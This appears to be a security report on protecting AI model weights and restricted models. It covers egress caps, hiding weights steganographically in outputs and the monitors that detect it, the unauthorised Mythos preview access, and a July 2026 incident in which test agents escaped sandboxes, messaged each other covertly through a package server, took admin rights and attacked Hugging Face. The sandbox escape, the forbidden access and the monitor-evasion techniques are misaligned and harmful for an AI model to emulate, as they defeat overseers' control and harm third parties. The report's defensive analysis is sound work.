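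More recent estimates are less favourable to a lifetime limit. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts a frontier model at roughly 1 terabyte and OpenAI's text output at roughly 1 terabyte a day. If these estimates are anywhere near right, a large public service sends out as much data as its model's weights contain every day or so. Even compressed tenfold, six months of output would be larger than the weights. A cap on such a service can still give defenders more time to detect a theft, which is the post's main argument for a cap.

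How long a cap on outgoing data would delay a theft depends on how far the company can compress its legitimate output. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small model adapted to different subjects to compress real chatbot conversations to about 9% of their original size, or between 1 and 2 bits per token. When the strong model briefly rewrote its answers to mathematics problems before compression, the result was 3% to 4% of the original size. The blog post on the same research estimates that a cap would delay a theft by one day without compression, 10 days with the first method and about 20 with the second. A thief who shrinks the weights fourfold would reduce the 10 days to two and a half.

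The researchers also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and asks the strong model inside ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave. Depending on the test, the small model corrected between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had got wrong but the strong model could solve. On several tests it did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so the strong model often contributed little. The method is not ready for customers, and even ordinary arithmetic coding can fail if small numerical differences make the two copies of the weak model disagree.

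### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. Security systems can block unusual amounts of traffic. Anthropic aims to lower the limits until even a thief who has broken into much of its other infrastructure would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected.

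That is a goal, and the document doesn't include the current limits or any test results. Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems before it could set limits, and it says this improved detection and response, which may have been the more immediate benefit. Anthropic also sees the controls as preparation for possibly moving the weights to a network with no outside connections.

The wider set of protections is designed to stop criminals, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights. It is not designed to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process weights. Those states and insiders are the attackers most likely to have the patience for a slow transfer.

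### The cap in the SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies keep every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights in a *weight enclave*, an isolated part of the network, and use hardware to cap the traffic leaving it. The cap should work "even if attempts go undetected", and monitoring the traffic is an additional safeguard.

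Without detection, the transfer has to take longer than the weights remain worth stealing. If that time is L seconds and the thief can compress the weights k-fold, the cap must satisfy

r < 8S / (k × L)

The draft leaves the limit open. As an illustration, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* suggests that a theft lasting two years might no longer matter, because newer models would have overtaken the stolen one. For the theft of a two-terabyte checkpoint, compressed fourteenfold, to take that long, the cap would have to be about 18 kilobits a second, or about 200 megabytes a day. At two bytes per token, that allows about 100 million tokens a day, which is enough for a research team but not for a large public chatbot.

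Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap assumes the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and they call for other controls where this is not true. They mainly consider a company whose best model does AI research internally, so that serving customers matters less. Such a company could remove the model's reasoning from its answers or combine many results into one before sending them out. The strongest model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

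### Ways around a cap

A cap has to leave room for busy periods, and a thief can use that room at other times. Suppose a service sends 1 terabyte a day on average under a cap of 1.5 terabytes. A thief could remove a one-terabyte model in two days without delaying any customer's answer. Under a tighter cap, theft at that rate would displace real answers, and customers would complain. Services that produce video need much higher caps. Brown and colleagues assume that a person who uses images, voice and video receives nearly 40,000 times as much data a day as one who uses only text. They suggest generating images, voice and video on separate servers, so that the machines holding the language model's weights send out only text.

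If a patient thief stays below every alert threshold, a low cap on transfers is more dependable than longer running totals because it works even when nobody recognises the traffic as theft.

Training a model across several sites is harder under a cap. The sites have to exchange updates to the weights, and each exchange can be about as large as the model. The SL5 draft keeps each enclave at one site and forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so anything above the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange of drives a day, but they admit that the rule could make training across sites infeasible. One reason for the rule is that they are unsure whether encrypted long-distance connections could withstand attacks by the most capable states.

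Drives are also a risk, because a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and network caps don't apply to it. Redwood proposes a data centre with thick walls and a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and staff work in groups that watch one another. Forcing a thief to enter the building would be a large gain, since it rules out purely remote attacks. But if a company follows the SL5 draft and regularly moves weights on drives, carrying a drive out of the building becomes routine. The company should track every drive and never give the courier the decryption key.

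A cap protects small models much less. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, which could be transferred out in about three hours at 10 megabits a second. An *adapter*, a small file of changes that customises a model, may be only 100 megabytes and would take 2.4 hours to transfer under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day. Training code and research notes can be smaller still. For all of these, access records and honeytokens are more useful than traffic limits.

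A cap would also do little to hinder an intruder who runs the model on the company's own chips, because even a long answer is only a few kilobytes. Redwood considers this kind of intrusion less serious than theft but still a major problem.

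## Checking model outputs for hidden weights

Even a strict cap on outgoing data has to allow answers to customers. An intruder who controls an *inference server*, a machine that runs the model and generates those answers, could hide pieces of the weights in them. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking material is called *steganography*. A language model often has several reasonable next tokens to choose from, and the intruder could use these choices to pass data to an accomplice posing as a customer. The answers would read normally and the amount of traffic wouldn't change, so volume alerts wouldn't go off.

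*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to check a model's answers for hidden weights. The server picks among likely tokens using random numbers, which it calculates from a starting value called a *seed*. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the choices and compare them with what the server sent.

### The security game

Cryptographers often define security as a game with fixed rules. In this game, an attacker inside the inference server receives a seed and n random bits, which stand in for the weights, and writes a response. The defender's checking program, the *warden*, either passes the response or flags it. If the response passes, an accomplice outside tries to recover the bits, and the attacker wins only if the accomplice gets every bit right.

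Two numbers describe how good a warden is. The first, α, is the chance that it flags an honest response. The second, ε, is the amount by which the attacker's chance of winning exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of guessing all n bits blindly. Both have to be low, since a warden that flagged everything would stop every theft but also keep customers from using the model.

The rules favor the attacker, whose accomplice can choose the prompts, knows the probability of every possible token and, in the main version, also has the seed. Even so, there is a limit that holds whatever method the attacker uses. If the warden would accept N different tokens at some point in a response, the attacker can send at most log₂ N bits there without being flagged. That is one bit if two tokens are acceptable and zero if only one is.

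### Logging and recomputing

The company's API server, which passes messages between customers and the inference server, logs each prompt, response and seed, along with the versions of the model and code. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random and checks them with a trusted copy of the model. The security team investigates any large discrepancies.

The verification server gives the model the prompt and the complete logged response. In one pass, the model calculates scores for the next token at every position, and the server uses the seed to work out which token should have appeared at each one. The server doesn't generate a new response because a single different token would change everything after it. Processing existing text is also typically three to five times as fast as generating it.

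### Why honest answers don't match exactly

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s together first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

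AI chips add up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is processing together. Different orders give slightly different totals, which can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher. The effects can be larger in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their parts, because a small change may send a token through a different part.

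*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measured how often honest servers and a verifier chose the same token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was about 99% on every honest setup. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the rate was 97% when the server used an older type of chip than the verifier, and 95% when the server used different serving software. The paper's general figure of over 98% is therefore too high for some setups.

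### Telling rounding from tampering

To see how the verifier treats a mismatch, suppose a response so far reads "The soup tasted". vLLM, a popular program for serving models, adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, a method known as *Gumbel-Max*. The seed makes the random numbers the same on both servers, but rounding makes the scores slightly different.

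| Next word | Inference server: score + random number | Verification server: score + random number |
|---|---|---|
| salty | 2.10 + 0.40 = 2.50 | 2.09 + 0.40 = 2.49 |
| good | 2.30 + 0.18 = 2.48 | 2.33 + 0.18 = 2.51 |
| strange | 1.20 + 0.60 = 1.80 | 1.20 + 0.60 = 1.80 |

The inference server honestly sends "salty", but the verification server expects "good". The totals for these words differ by only 0.02 on the verification server. The paper's estimator for this method, Token-DiFR, calculates how likely it is that rounding alone produced the mismatch. With only one rival token, the probability is

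P = Φ(−gap / (σ√2))

where σ is the typical size of the rounding differences and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If σ is 0.1, the probability for "salty" is about 44%, so the mismatch is unremarkable. If the server had sent "strange", the gap would be 0.71 and the probability about one in four million.

The other estimator, Token-IPT-DiFR, is for software that divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, with longer segments for more likely tokens. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains it. For example, "salty" might occupy 0 to 0.38, "good" 0.38 to 0.85 and "strange" the rest. If the random number is 0.39, the correct choice is "good", but a slight shift in the boundary would make it "salty". The estimator centres a narrow bell curve on 0.39 and measures how much of the curve lies over the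 segment of the token the server sent.

The warden flags tokens whose estimated probability is below a threshold. A lower threshold produces fewer false flags, but it also accepts more tokens, so an attacker can hide more data in the output.

Token-DiFR alone was not accurate enough because, in tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B, it gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score. The researchers therefore also ranked each improbable token by the model's score before the random numbers were added. They call the token suspicious if it ranks in roughly the top eight and dangerous otherwise. A suspicious token can carry about 3 bits, compared with about 16 for a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

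### How much the check slows a theft

The researchers tested Token-DiFR on four open-weight models with about 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and responses of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens. This would make a theft take more than 200 times as long, so a two-day theft would take over a year. If the thief first compressed the weights fourteenfold, it would take about a month.

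The factor of 200 probably overstates the check's benefit. The theoretical maximum assumes that an unchecked attacker could send any token at all, which would produce gibberish that a much simpler filter could catch. An attacker who wants normal-looking text has less room. Measurements by Karvonen and colleagues imply that Qwen3-30B-A3B's ordinary choices contain about 0.4 bits of randomness per token, which is the most an attacker can send by hiding entirely within that randomness. The check lowers this limit to about 0.08 bits, a factor of only five. The benefit would be larger if the accomplice asked for less predictable output, such as lists of random numbers. Also, 0.08 bits is an upper limit that a real attack might not reach.

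### The cost of checking

The company only needs to check a small sample. If 1% of responses contain hidden data, 460 random checks give a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and 12,460 checks give the same chance of including at least 100. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the service. For a service that sends 500 million two-kilobyte messages a day, or a terabyte of text, 12,460 checks would cover one message in 40,000. Checking is also faster than generating, so one verification chip could check a sample from more than 100,000 inference chips.

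False flags are a larger problem. With a false positive rate of 0.01% per token, about 5% of honest 500-token responses would contain at least one flagged token. That is roughly 600 of the 12,460 responses checked each day, too many to investigate individually. The company needs to choose its own rule for combining weak evidence from many responses, because the 2025 paper doesn't specify one.

These checks also find ordinary faults, which gives companies a reason to run them even if they think this kind of theft is unlikely. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that stopped its servers from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. In their own tests, Token-DiFR detected several simulated bugs and a model running at reduced precision.

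### Combining evidence from many responses

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) simulated attacks and developed a rule for combining the evidence. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2025 papers, so this is not an independent test of the scheme.

The first rule tested was the simplest, an alarm at the first dangerous token. Across 250 responses, it gave a false alarm for nearly every honest server. It also missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, because those attacks used only high-ranking tokens, which the rule classified as suspicious at worst.

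Their replacement looks at how wide the gap is when a mismatch occurs. Honest mismatches are common, appearing in 41% to 87% of complete responses depending on the model, but most involve a near-tie. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and, after each response, multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the response contains a mismatch with a gap above a set size, and 0 if it doesn't. The value q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest responses contain such a mismatch, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If q is 10% and λ is 5, a response with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other response halves it. An honest server's score therefore doesn't grow on average. The real monitor runs seven of these scores for different gap sizes and averages them.

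The alarm goes off if the average reaches 200. The chance that an honest server ever triggers it is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, if the prompts and equipment stay similar to those used to estimate q. This is much better than rules that eventually trigger a false alarm on every honest server.

The monitor detected every simulated attack by an intruder without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. An intruder with the seed is harder to catch because they can confine the hidden data to places where two tokens are nearly tied. The table shows the fastest such attack on each model.

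| Model | Honest tokens that don't match | Hidden bits per token | Attacks detected within 250 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |

The two models that hid the attacks are both mixture-of-experts models, although four models are too few to show that this design is the cause. At 0.030 bits per token, a service that writes 250 billion tokens a day (about a terabyte of text) would take almost six years to leak a two-terabyte checkpoint. Compressing the checkpoint fourteenfold would cut that to five months. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,400 tokens, or 17 long responses, so the check protects small secrets much less.

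Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues estimated q from only 125 responses per model. A company could use millions, which would allow tighter limits and probably reveal slower leaks. But their servers handled one request at a time, and a busy service with several types of chip would produce more mismatches without any attack, making those caused by an attacker harder to spot.

The results also suggest keeping the seed away from the inference server as a practical defence. A separate trusted machine would have to supply the random numbers or choose the tokens. The company can also stop giving customers the probabilities of likely tokens, which the accomplice needed to decode both simulated attacks. Anthropic's main interface already omits these probabilities. An attacker could still use a slower code that the accomplice can read from the text alone.

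### What must be trusted

The limit on hidden data holds only if several other parts of the system are secure.

| Assumption | What an attacker could do if it were false |
|---|---|
| The verification server is honest | Approve altered responses |
| The log records every prompt, response and seed correctly | Log an honest response but send a different one |
| Nobody can predict which responses the company will check | Hide data only in the others |
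| The attacker can't influence the seed | Try many seeds and send whichever honest response happens to carry the right data |
| The inference server has no other way to send data | Use another connection, or vary the timing of responses |

The verification server is easier to protect than the inference servers because it can be slow and simple. It can run on an almost completely isolated network and send out only its verdicts. If the company discovers an intruder, it can run the checks with code saved before the break-in. It can also check old logs. The version of *DiFR* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 notes that the method can check any past request if the company kept the seed. By the time a past request is checked, the accomplice already has the response, unless the company holds responses back until they pass.

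The checks can't detect someone copying a checkpoint from a backup or carrying it out on a drive. They also can't detect distillation, because the rival collects answers that the model generated normally. No one in this line of research has tested the checks with *speculative decoding*, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely draft, which would give an attacker more tokens to choose from.

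Even when a model's output tokens contain no hidden data, the network packets carrying them can. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway to prevent this. It overwrites packet fields that a sender can set freely, evens out packet timing, and records a hash of everything that passes so that an auditor can check the contents later. They intended it to verify international agreements on AI and have not yet built it, but it could also protect weights.

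The gateway doesn't recompute responses, a task Cankaya and colleagues leave to other work, so an attacker could still hide some data in numerical variation. A company could close this gap by removing the variation. Special software can already make a model's calculations repeat exactly on identical equipment, though it runs more slowly. Any mismatch would then indicate a fault or tampering. Removing the variation is harder for a company that uses several types of chip, and the checks would still require trustworthy logs and seeds.

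## Unauthorised use of a restricted preview: Claude Mythos, April 2026

Output checks can catch someone hiding weights in a model's answers, but they don't help against people who only want to use the model. In April 2026, a small group reportedly spent two weeks using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public.

### From announcement to discovery

Anthropic announced the preview on 7 April 2026. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* explains that Anthropic restricted access because the model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in members' own systems and in important open-source software. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) names eleven outside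 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions about 40 other organisations. Thousands of people at these organisations probably had access, according to a security executive quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026).

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. The story relied on one unnamed person and on documents Bloomberg had viewed. An excerpt of the story on Slashdot shows that this person was also the contractor whose access the group used. The source therefore knew the events first-hand but had a reason to make them sound harmless.

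According to this person, the group belongs to a private Discord channel where members hunt for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search sites such as GitHub. They gave Mythos simple tasks such as building websites and avoided anything to do with hacking, so that Anthropic would be less likely to notice. The person also said the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

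Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos that day, but it can't show when the access began or what else the members asked the model to do. The claim about other models rests on the person's word.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had no sign of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems.

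### The contractor, the guess and the Mercor breach

The contractor already had permission to use some Anthropic models and evaluation software through a company they had done evaluation work for. The group then guessed where Mythos was online, based on the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. Bloomberg's source said details of this format came from a breach at Mercor.

Mercor is a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Attackers had compromised LiteLLM, the software library mentioned earlier, and Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was one of thousands of companies affected. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP and the intrusion into Mercor to Lapsus$. The article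 also reports that the thieves allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data. The security company Halborn (2026) lists Anthropic's naming conventions among the stolen data.

A four-terabyte transfer is conspicuous, but the part useful to this group was a short naming pattern. The data left Mercor's network, so Anthropic's own sensors could not have recorded the theft. Anthropic had some warning, because Fortune reported the breach on 2 April, five days before the launch. Reports that the thieves had taken information about customers' AI projects were still unconfirmed then. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik nevertheless called the failure "entirely imaginable" in an interview with Hart (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, and Anthropic could have changed its naming format as a precaution.

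However, a correct guess should not have been enough to use the model, because the server should still check whether the account has permission. The blogger Kyars (2026) argues that Anthropic or the vendor had tied permission too loosely to the vendor's environment or the evaluation account, so anyone with that access could use Mythos once they knew where it was. A software security executive quoted in Underhill's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (2026) similarly said the users had reportedly just changed a model name. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from anyone known to have seen the logs.

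The reports concern use of the model, not theft of its weights. The group sent prompts and received answers, so Anthropic could stop this by revoking its access. AI Pulse's *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (2026), a summary of a story in The Verge, reports that the group had access for two weeks before losing it. In that time, a more hostile group could still have found flaws in other organisations' software and kept the results.

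### How Anthropic found out

Anthropic apparently learned of the access from a journalist. Hart writes that a reporter, not Anthropic, uncovered it, and Anthropic's own statement said it was investigating a report. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's monitoring had raised an alert. It may have raised one that Anthropic never disclosed, but any such alert had not led to an effective response, because the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

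The records that could have revealed the group probably existed. Olejnik told Hart that Anthropic can log and track use of its models. If so, this resembles the Ding case, in which Google logged the uploads but nobody recognised them as theft. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted to errors in several processes, including monitoring and security, and said that this standard of rigour would be too low for more capable models. But those errors occurred during the model's development and may have been unrelated to partners' access.

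Anthropic does not appear to have published the findings of its investigation. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) described the full scope of the access as unclear. The vendor's name and the number of requests the group sent are not public. It is also not publicly known whether the vendor had permission to test Mythos, whether the group really used other unreleased models, or whether anyone else had found the same route.

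In June, a separate suspicion arose about access to Mythos from China. Anthropic blocked public access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government imposed export restrictions on them. The government did so partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos 5, according to a source cited in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). Semafor reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that it could not establish which organisation was involved, how it got access or how the White House had found out. The forecasting service FutureSearch put the chance that a China-linked organisation had obtained meaningful access at about 20%. It noted that SK Telecom, the South Korean company at the centre of the suspicion, was an authorised Glasswing partner.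 If the suspicion was about an authorised partner, a check for unauthorised accounts would have found nothing wrong.

### Signals that could have exposed the group

A company that gives each partner its own credentials can see which partner sent each request and check that partner against the list of those allowed to use the model. If the vendor was not allowed to use Mythos, this check would have exposed the group's first request, and the server could have refused it. If the vendor was allowed, its credentials would have looked normal and would have helped Anthropic find the source of the problem only after Bloomberg's call. Credentials for each individual would have been more useful, because one contractor's login would have shown the activity of several people.

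A rule that flags requests for unannounced models would probably not have caught the use of Mythos, because its name had leaked before the launch and Anthropic announced it on the day the group gained access. Wrong guesses might have exposed the group, since each leaves a failed request in a log, but nobody has said how many guesses the group needed. If the group also used the other models, an evaluation account was calling models that few people knew existed, and a program that compared each request with the account's assigned tests should have detected this.

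Use from unexpected accounts or places is a weaker signal here. Several people sharing one contractor's access might have logged in from different cities at the same time, but if their requests all passed through the vendor's servers, Anthropic would have seen only the vendor's usual address. The vendor would have had a better chance than Anthropic of catching the group through its logins. Users can also disguise their location. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes increasingly sophisticated ways around Anthropic's location checks, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes proxy servers that relay requests through accounts that appear legitimate.

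Sticking to harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, would have helped the group avoid a filter for hacking requests. Those tasks might have stood out at a Glasswing partner, because partners were given access to find security flaws. But the group came in through a vendor that evaluates models, and an evaluator might well ask a model to build a website. A baseline of the vendor's normal use would therefore have been a poor detector unless it also recorded which tests the vendor had agreed to run.

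Still, unusual activity is easier to find in a small preview than in a public service. Suppose 5,000 authorised people send 50 requests each a day, and five intruders do the same. If a program flags 90% of the intruders' requests and 1% of everyone else's, it produces 225 true flags and 2,500 false ones, so about one flag in 12 is correct. An analyst who groups the flags by account will find 45 a day on each intruder's account and an average of half a flag on each honest one. If the intruders share one account, that account will have 225. Real differences would be smaller, because some honest users do unusual work all day, but reviewing a few odd accounts is far easier than reviewing every flagged request.

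Decoy endpoints fit this case best, because the group had to guess an address. If Anthropic had set up four decoys that looked as plausible as the real address, someone trying all five in random order would have had an 80% chance of reaching a decoy first. If the decoys had followed the old naming format and the real address had not, a guess based on the Mercor data could have reached only a decoy. Anthropic could also have put a different false model name in the documents it gave each vendor, so that a request for one of those names would show which vendor's documents had leaked. Anthropic has not said whether it had any decoys at the time.

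Decoys might have exposed the group on the first day, even if the vendor had permission to use Mythos. But checking each account's permission for each model is more important, because it would have stopped an unauthorised account even after a correct guess.

### Why vendor environments weaken detection

A model's developer and its vendor each see only part of how the model is used. The developer can record the requests that reach its servers, while the vendor has records of who logged in, from which machine and for what job. If the vendor sends all its staff's requests through one account, the developer can't tell whether a request came from a tester or a tester's friend. The vendor may see an unfamiliar login without knowing that the model it reached was off limits. Someone has to combine the two sets of records quickly enough to act on them. Subcontractors may also have relevant records.

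Evaluation vendors are particularly hard to monitor because their staff have good reason to send harmful requests, run models without the usual safeguards and automate thousands of attempts.

Incidents that Anthropic disclosed later in 2026 show how long a problem in a partner's environment can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests built by one evaluation partner. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had transcripts of what the models did, but found the first three cases only in July, through a special search of about 141,000 transcripts. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the activity themselves,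 according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

The search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, because it overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious. Unlike the Discord group, the models in these incidents had permission to be in the test environment, but both the incidents and the group's access show that a developer can hold records of a partner's activity and still fail to recognise a problem.

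### Controls on later models

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic had widened access to Mythos to about 200 organisations by June. This helped more defenders, but Anthropic then had about four times as many organisations to monitor. That month it also publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Safeguards inside the model reduce the harm an unauthorised user can do, but they don't detect that the user is unauthorised.

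In September, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, as Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (2026). Zero data retention generally means the AI company does not keep customers' prompts and answers. This protects customers' secrets, but if the monitoring misses something, the company can't go back and search the prompts as it did with the transcripts. A monitor that looks only for dangerous requests would also have missed a group building websites.

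Underhill recommends addresses that outsiders can't predict, permissions that last only as long as a task requires, regular reviews of contractors' accounts, and monitoring for unusual behaviour by users and vendors. These measures apply directly to this case, but Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly which of them it has adopted or how it now checks vendors' access to restricted models.

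Anthropic's monitoring did better in October, when researchers from the company Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. They reached some sales, staff and IT data, but no model weights. Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and closed the access the same day, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). The intrusion was on Anthropic's own systems, so the company did not have to rely on a vendor's records.

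## How the July 2026 intrusion into OpenAI and Hugging Face systems was detected

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its own AI agents when they escaped their sandboxes and broke into parts of its research network and the production systems that run Hugging Face's public service. No person had directed them to do this. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, and it has not reported any theft of model weights. But the agents collected credentials, moved between machines and gained administrator rights, as someone stealing weights might do. OpenAI's technical report, released on 26 August, lists what the company's monitoring detected before and during the intrusion and how staff responded.

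In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a piece of flawed software and must write a working attack on it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, an OpenAI-hosted package server that could download from the internet. Agents found they could leave notes for one another on this server and use it to reach outside websites. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

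According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its remedies, so the account of how OpenAI's staff handled the alerts comes only from OpenAI.

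### Notes between agents in May

OpenAI later found that an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents were using the server to reach the internet. Around that time, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access.

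Some staff had therefore seen both of the agents' main methods more than six weeks before the breach at Hugging Face, but the information did not reach the people who later needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board.

OpenAI hasn't explained why. One possible reason is that models often cheat during training, so a researcher may see a new trick as a fault in the task, while a security analyst would be more likely to treat forbidden internet access as a breach. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which makes it easier for each team to assume that another will handle it.

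### The port sweep of 27 June

On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get administrator rights and created two administrator accounts. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a *port sweep*, in which a program contacts machines on a network to find out which services they run. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test could continue.

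Detection worked, since the alert came within about a day and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. They underestimated how serious it was, which is understandable because port sweeps are normal in such a test. But these agents were sweeping OpenAI's research environment as well as attacking the software in their tasks, so the activity was not safe just because a test had caused it.

The responders also seem to have missed the new administrator accounts, since OpenAI reports that it did not find an unauthorised account until 5 July. Checking the server's list of users might have changed their decision. Agents kept control of the server for another eight days.

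### The outage of 5 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found the unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. They took the server offline, saved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. They also blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and OpenAI reported it to Artifactory's maker, JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

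This was a competent response to a hacked server, but it left the agents free to look for another way out. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and less than 47 hours later agents were using it to reach the internet again. They also started a new message board, this time writing their messages as directory names.

The response team had the alert but lacked the information from May, and its leaders did not know what responders had learned about the message board on 27 June. With both, they could have seen that agents had been communicating and looking for internet access for weeks. That would have been a reason to keep the tests closed until OpenAI had entirely removed the route through Artifactory.

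OpenAI's list of key events includes another possible warning from before the tests resumed. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. OpenAI doesn't say whether agents or staff checking the repair made them. If agents did, an alert on these failures could have shown that they were still trying to connect.

### No reported alert from 8 to 13 July

OpenAI does not report any alert from its own systems while the agents prepared and carried out the attack on Hugging Face, although useful records existed. On 9 July, for example, an agent took control of the machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent found a way around them through Artifactory. An attempt like this should trigger an urgent alert because the agent should not have been able to control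 that machine.

The base-rate problem doesn't explain the silence very well. METR puts the number of agents in these tests at tens of thousands. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 that used the message board were about one in 25. A detector that caught only half of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would have produced 600 true alerts and 288 false ones, so an analyst would soon have found a real one.

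The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes down as it works, that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". OpenAI had programs that checked such reasoning, but it had mainly used them on its staff's internal coding agents and not on research tests, so the evidence from this stage went unread.

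### Hugging Face's detection

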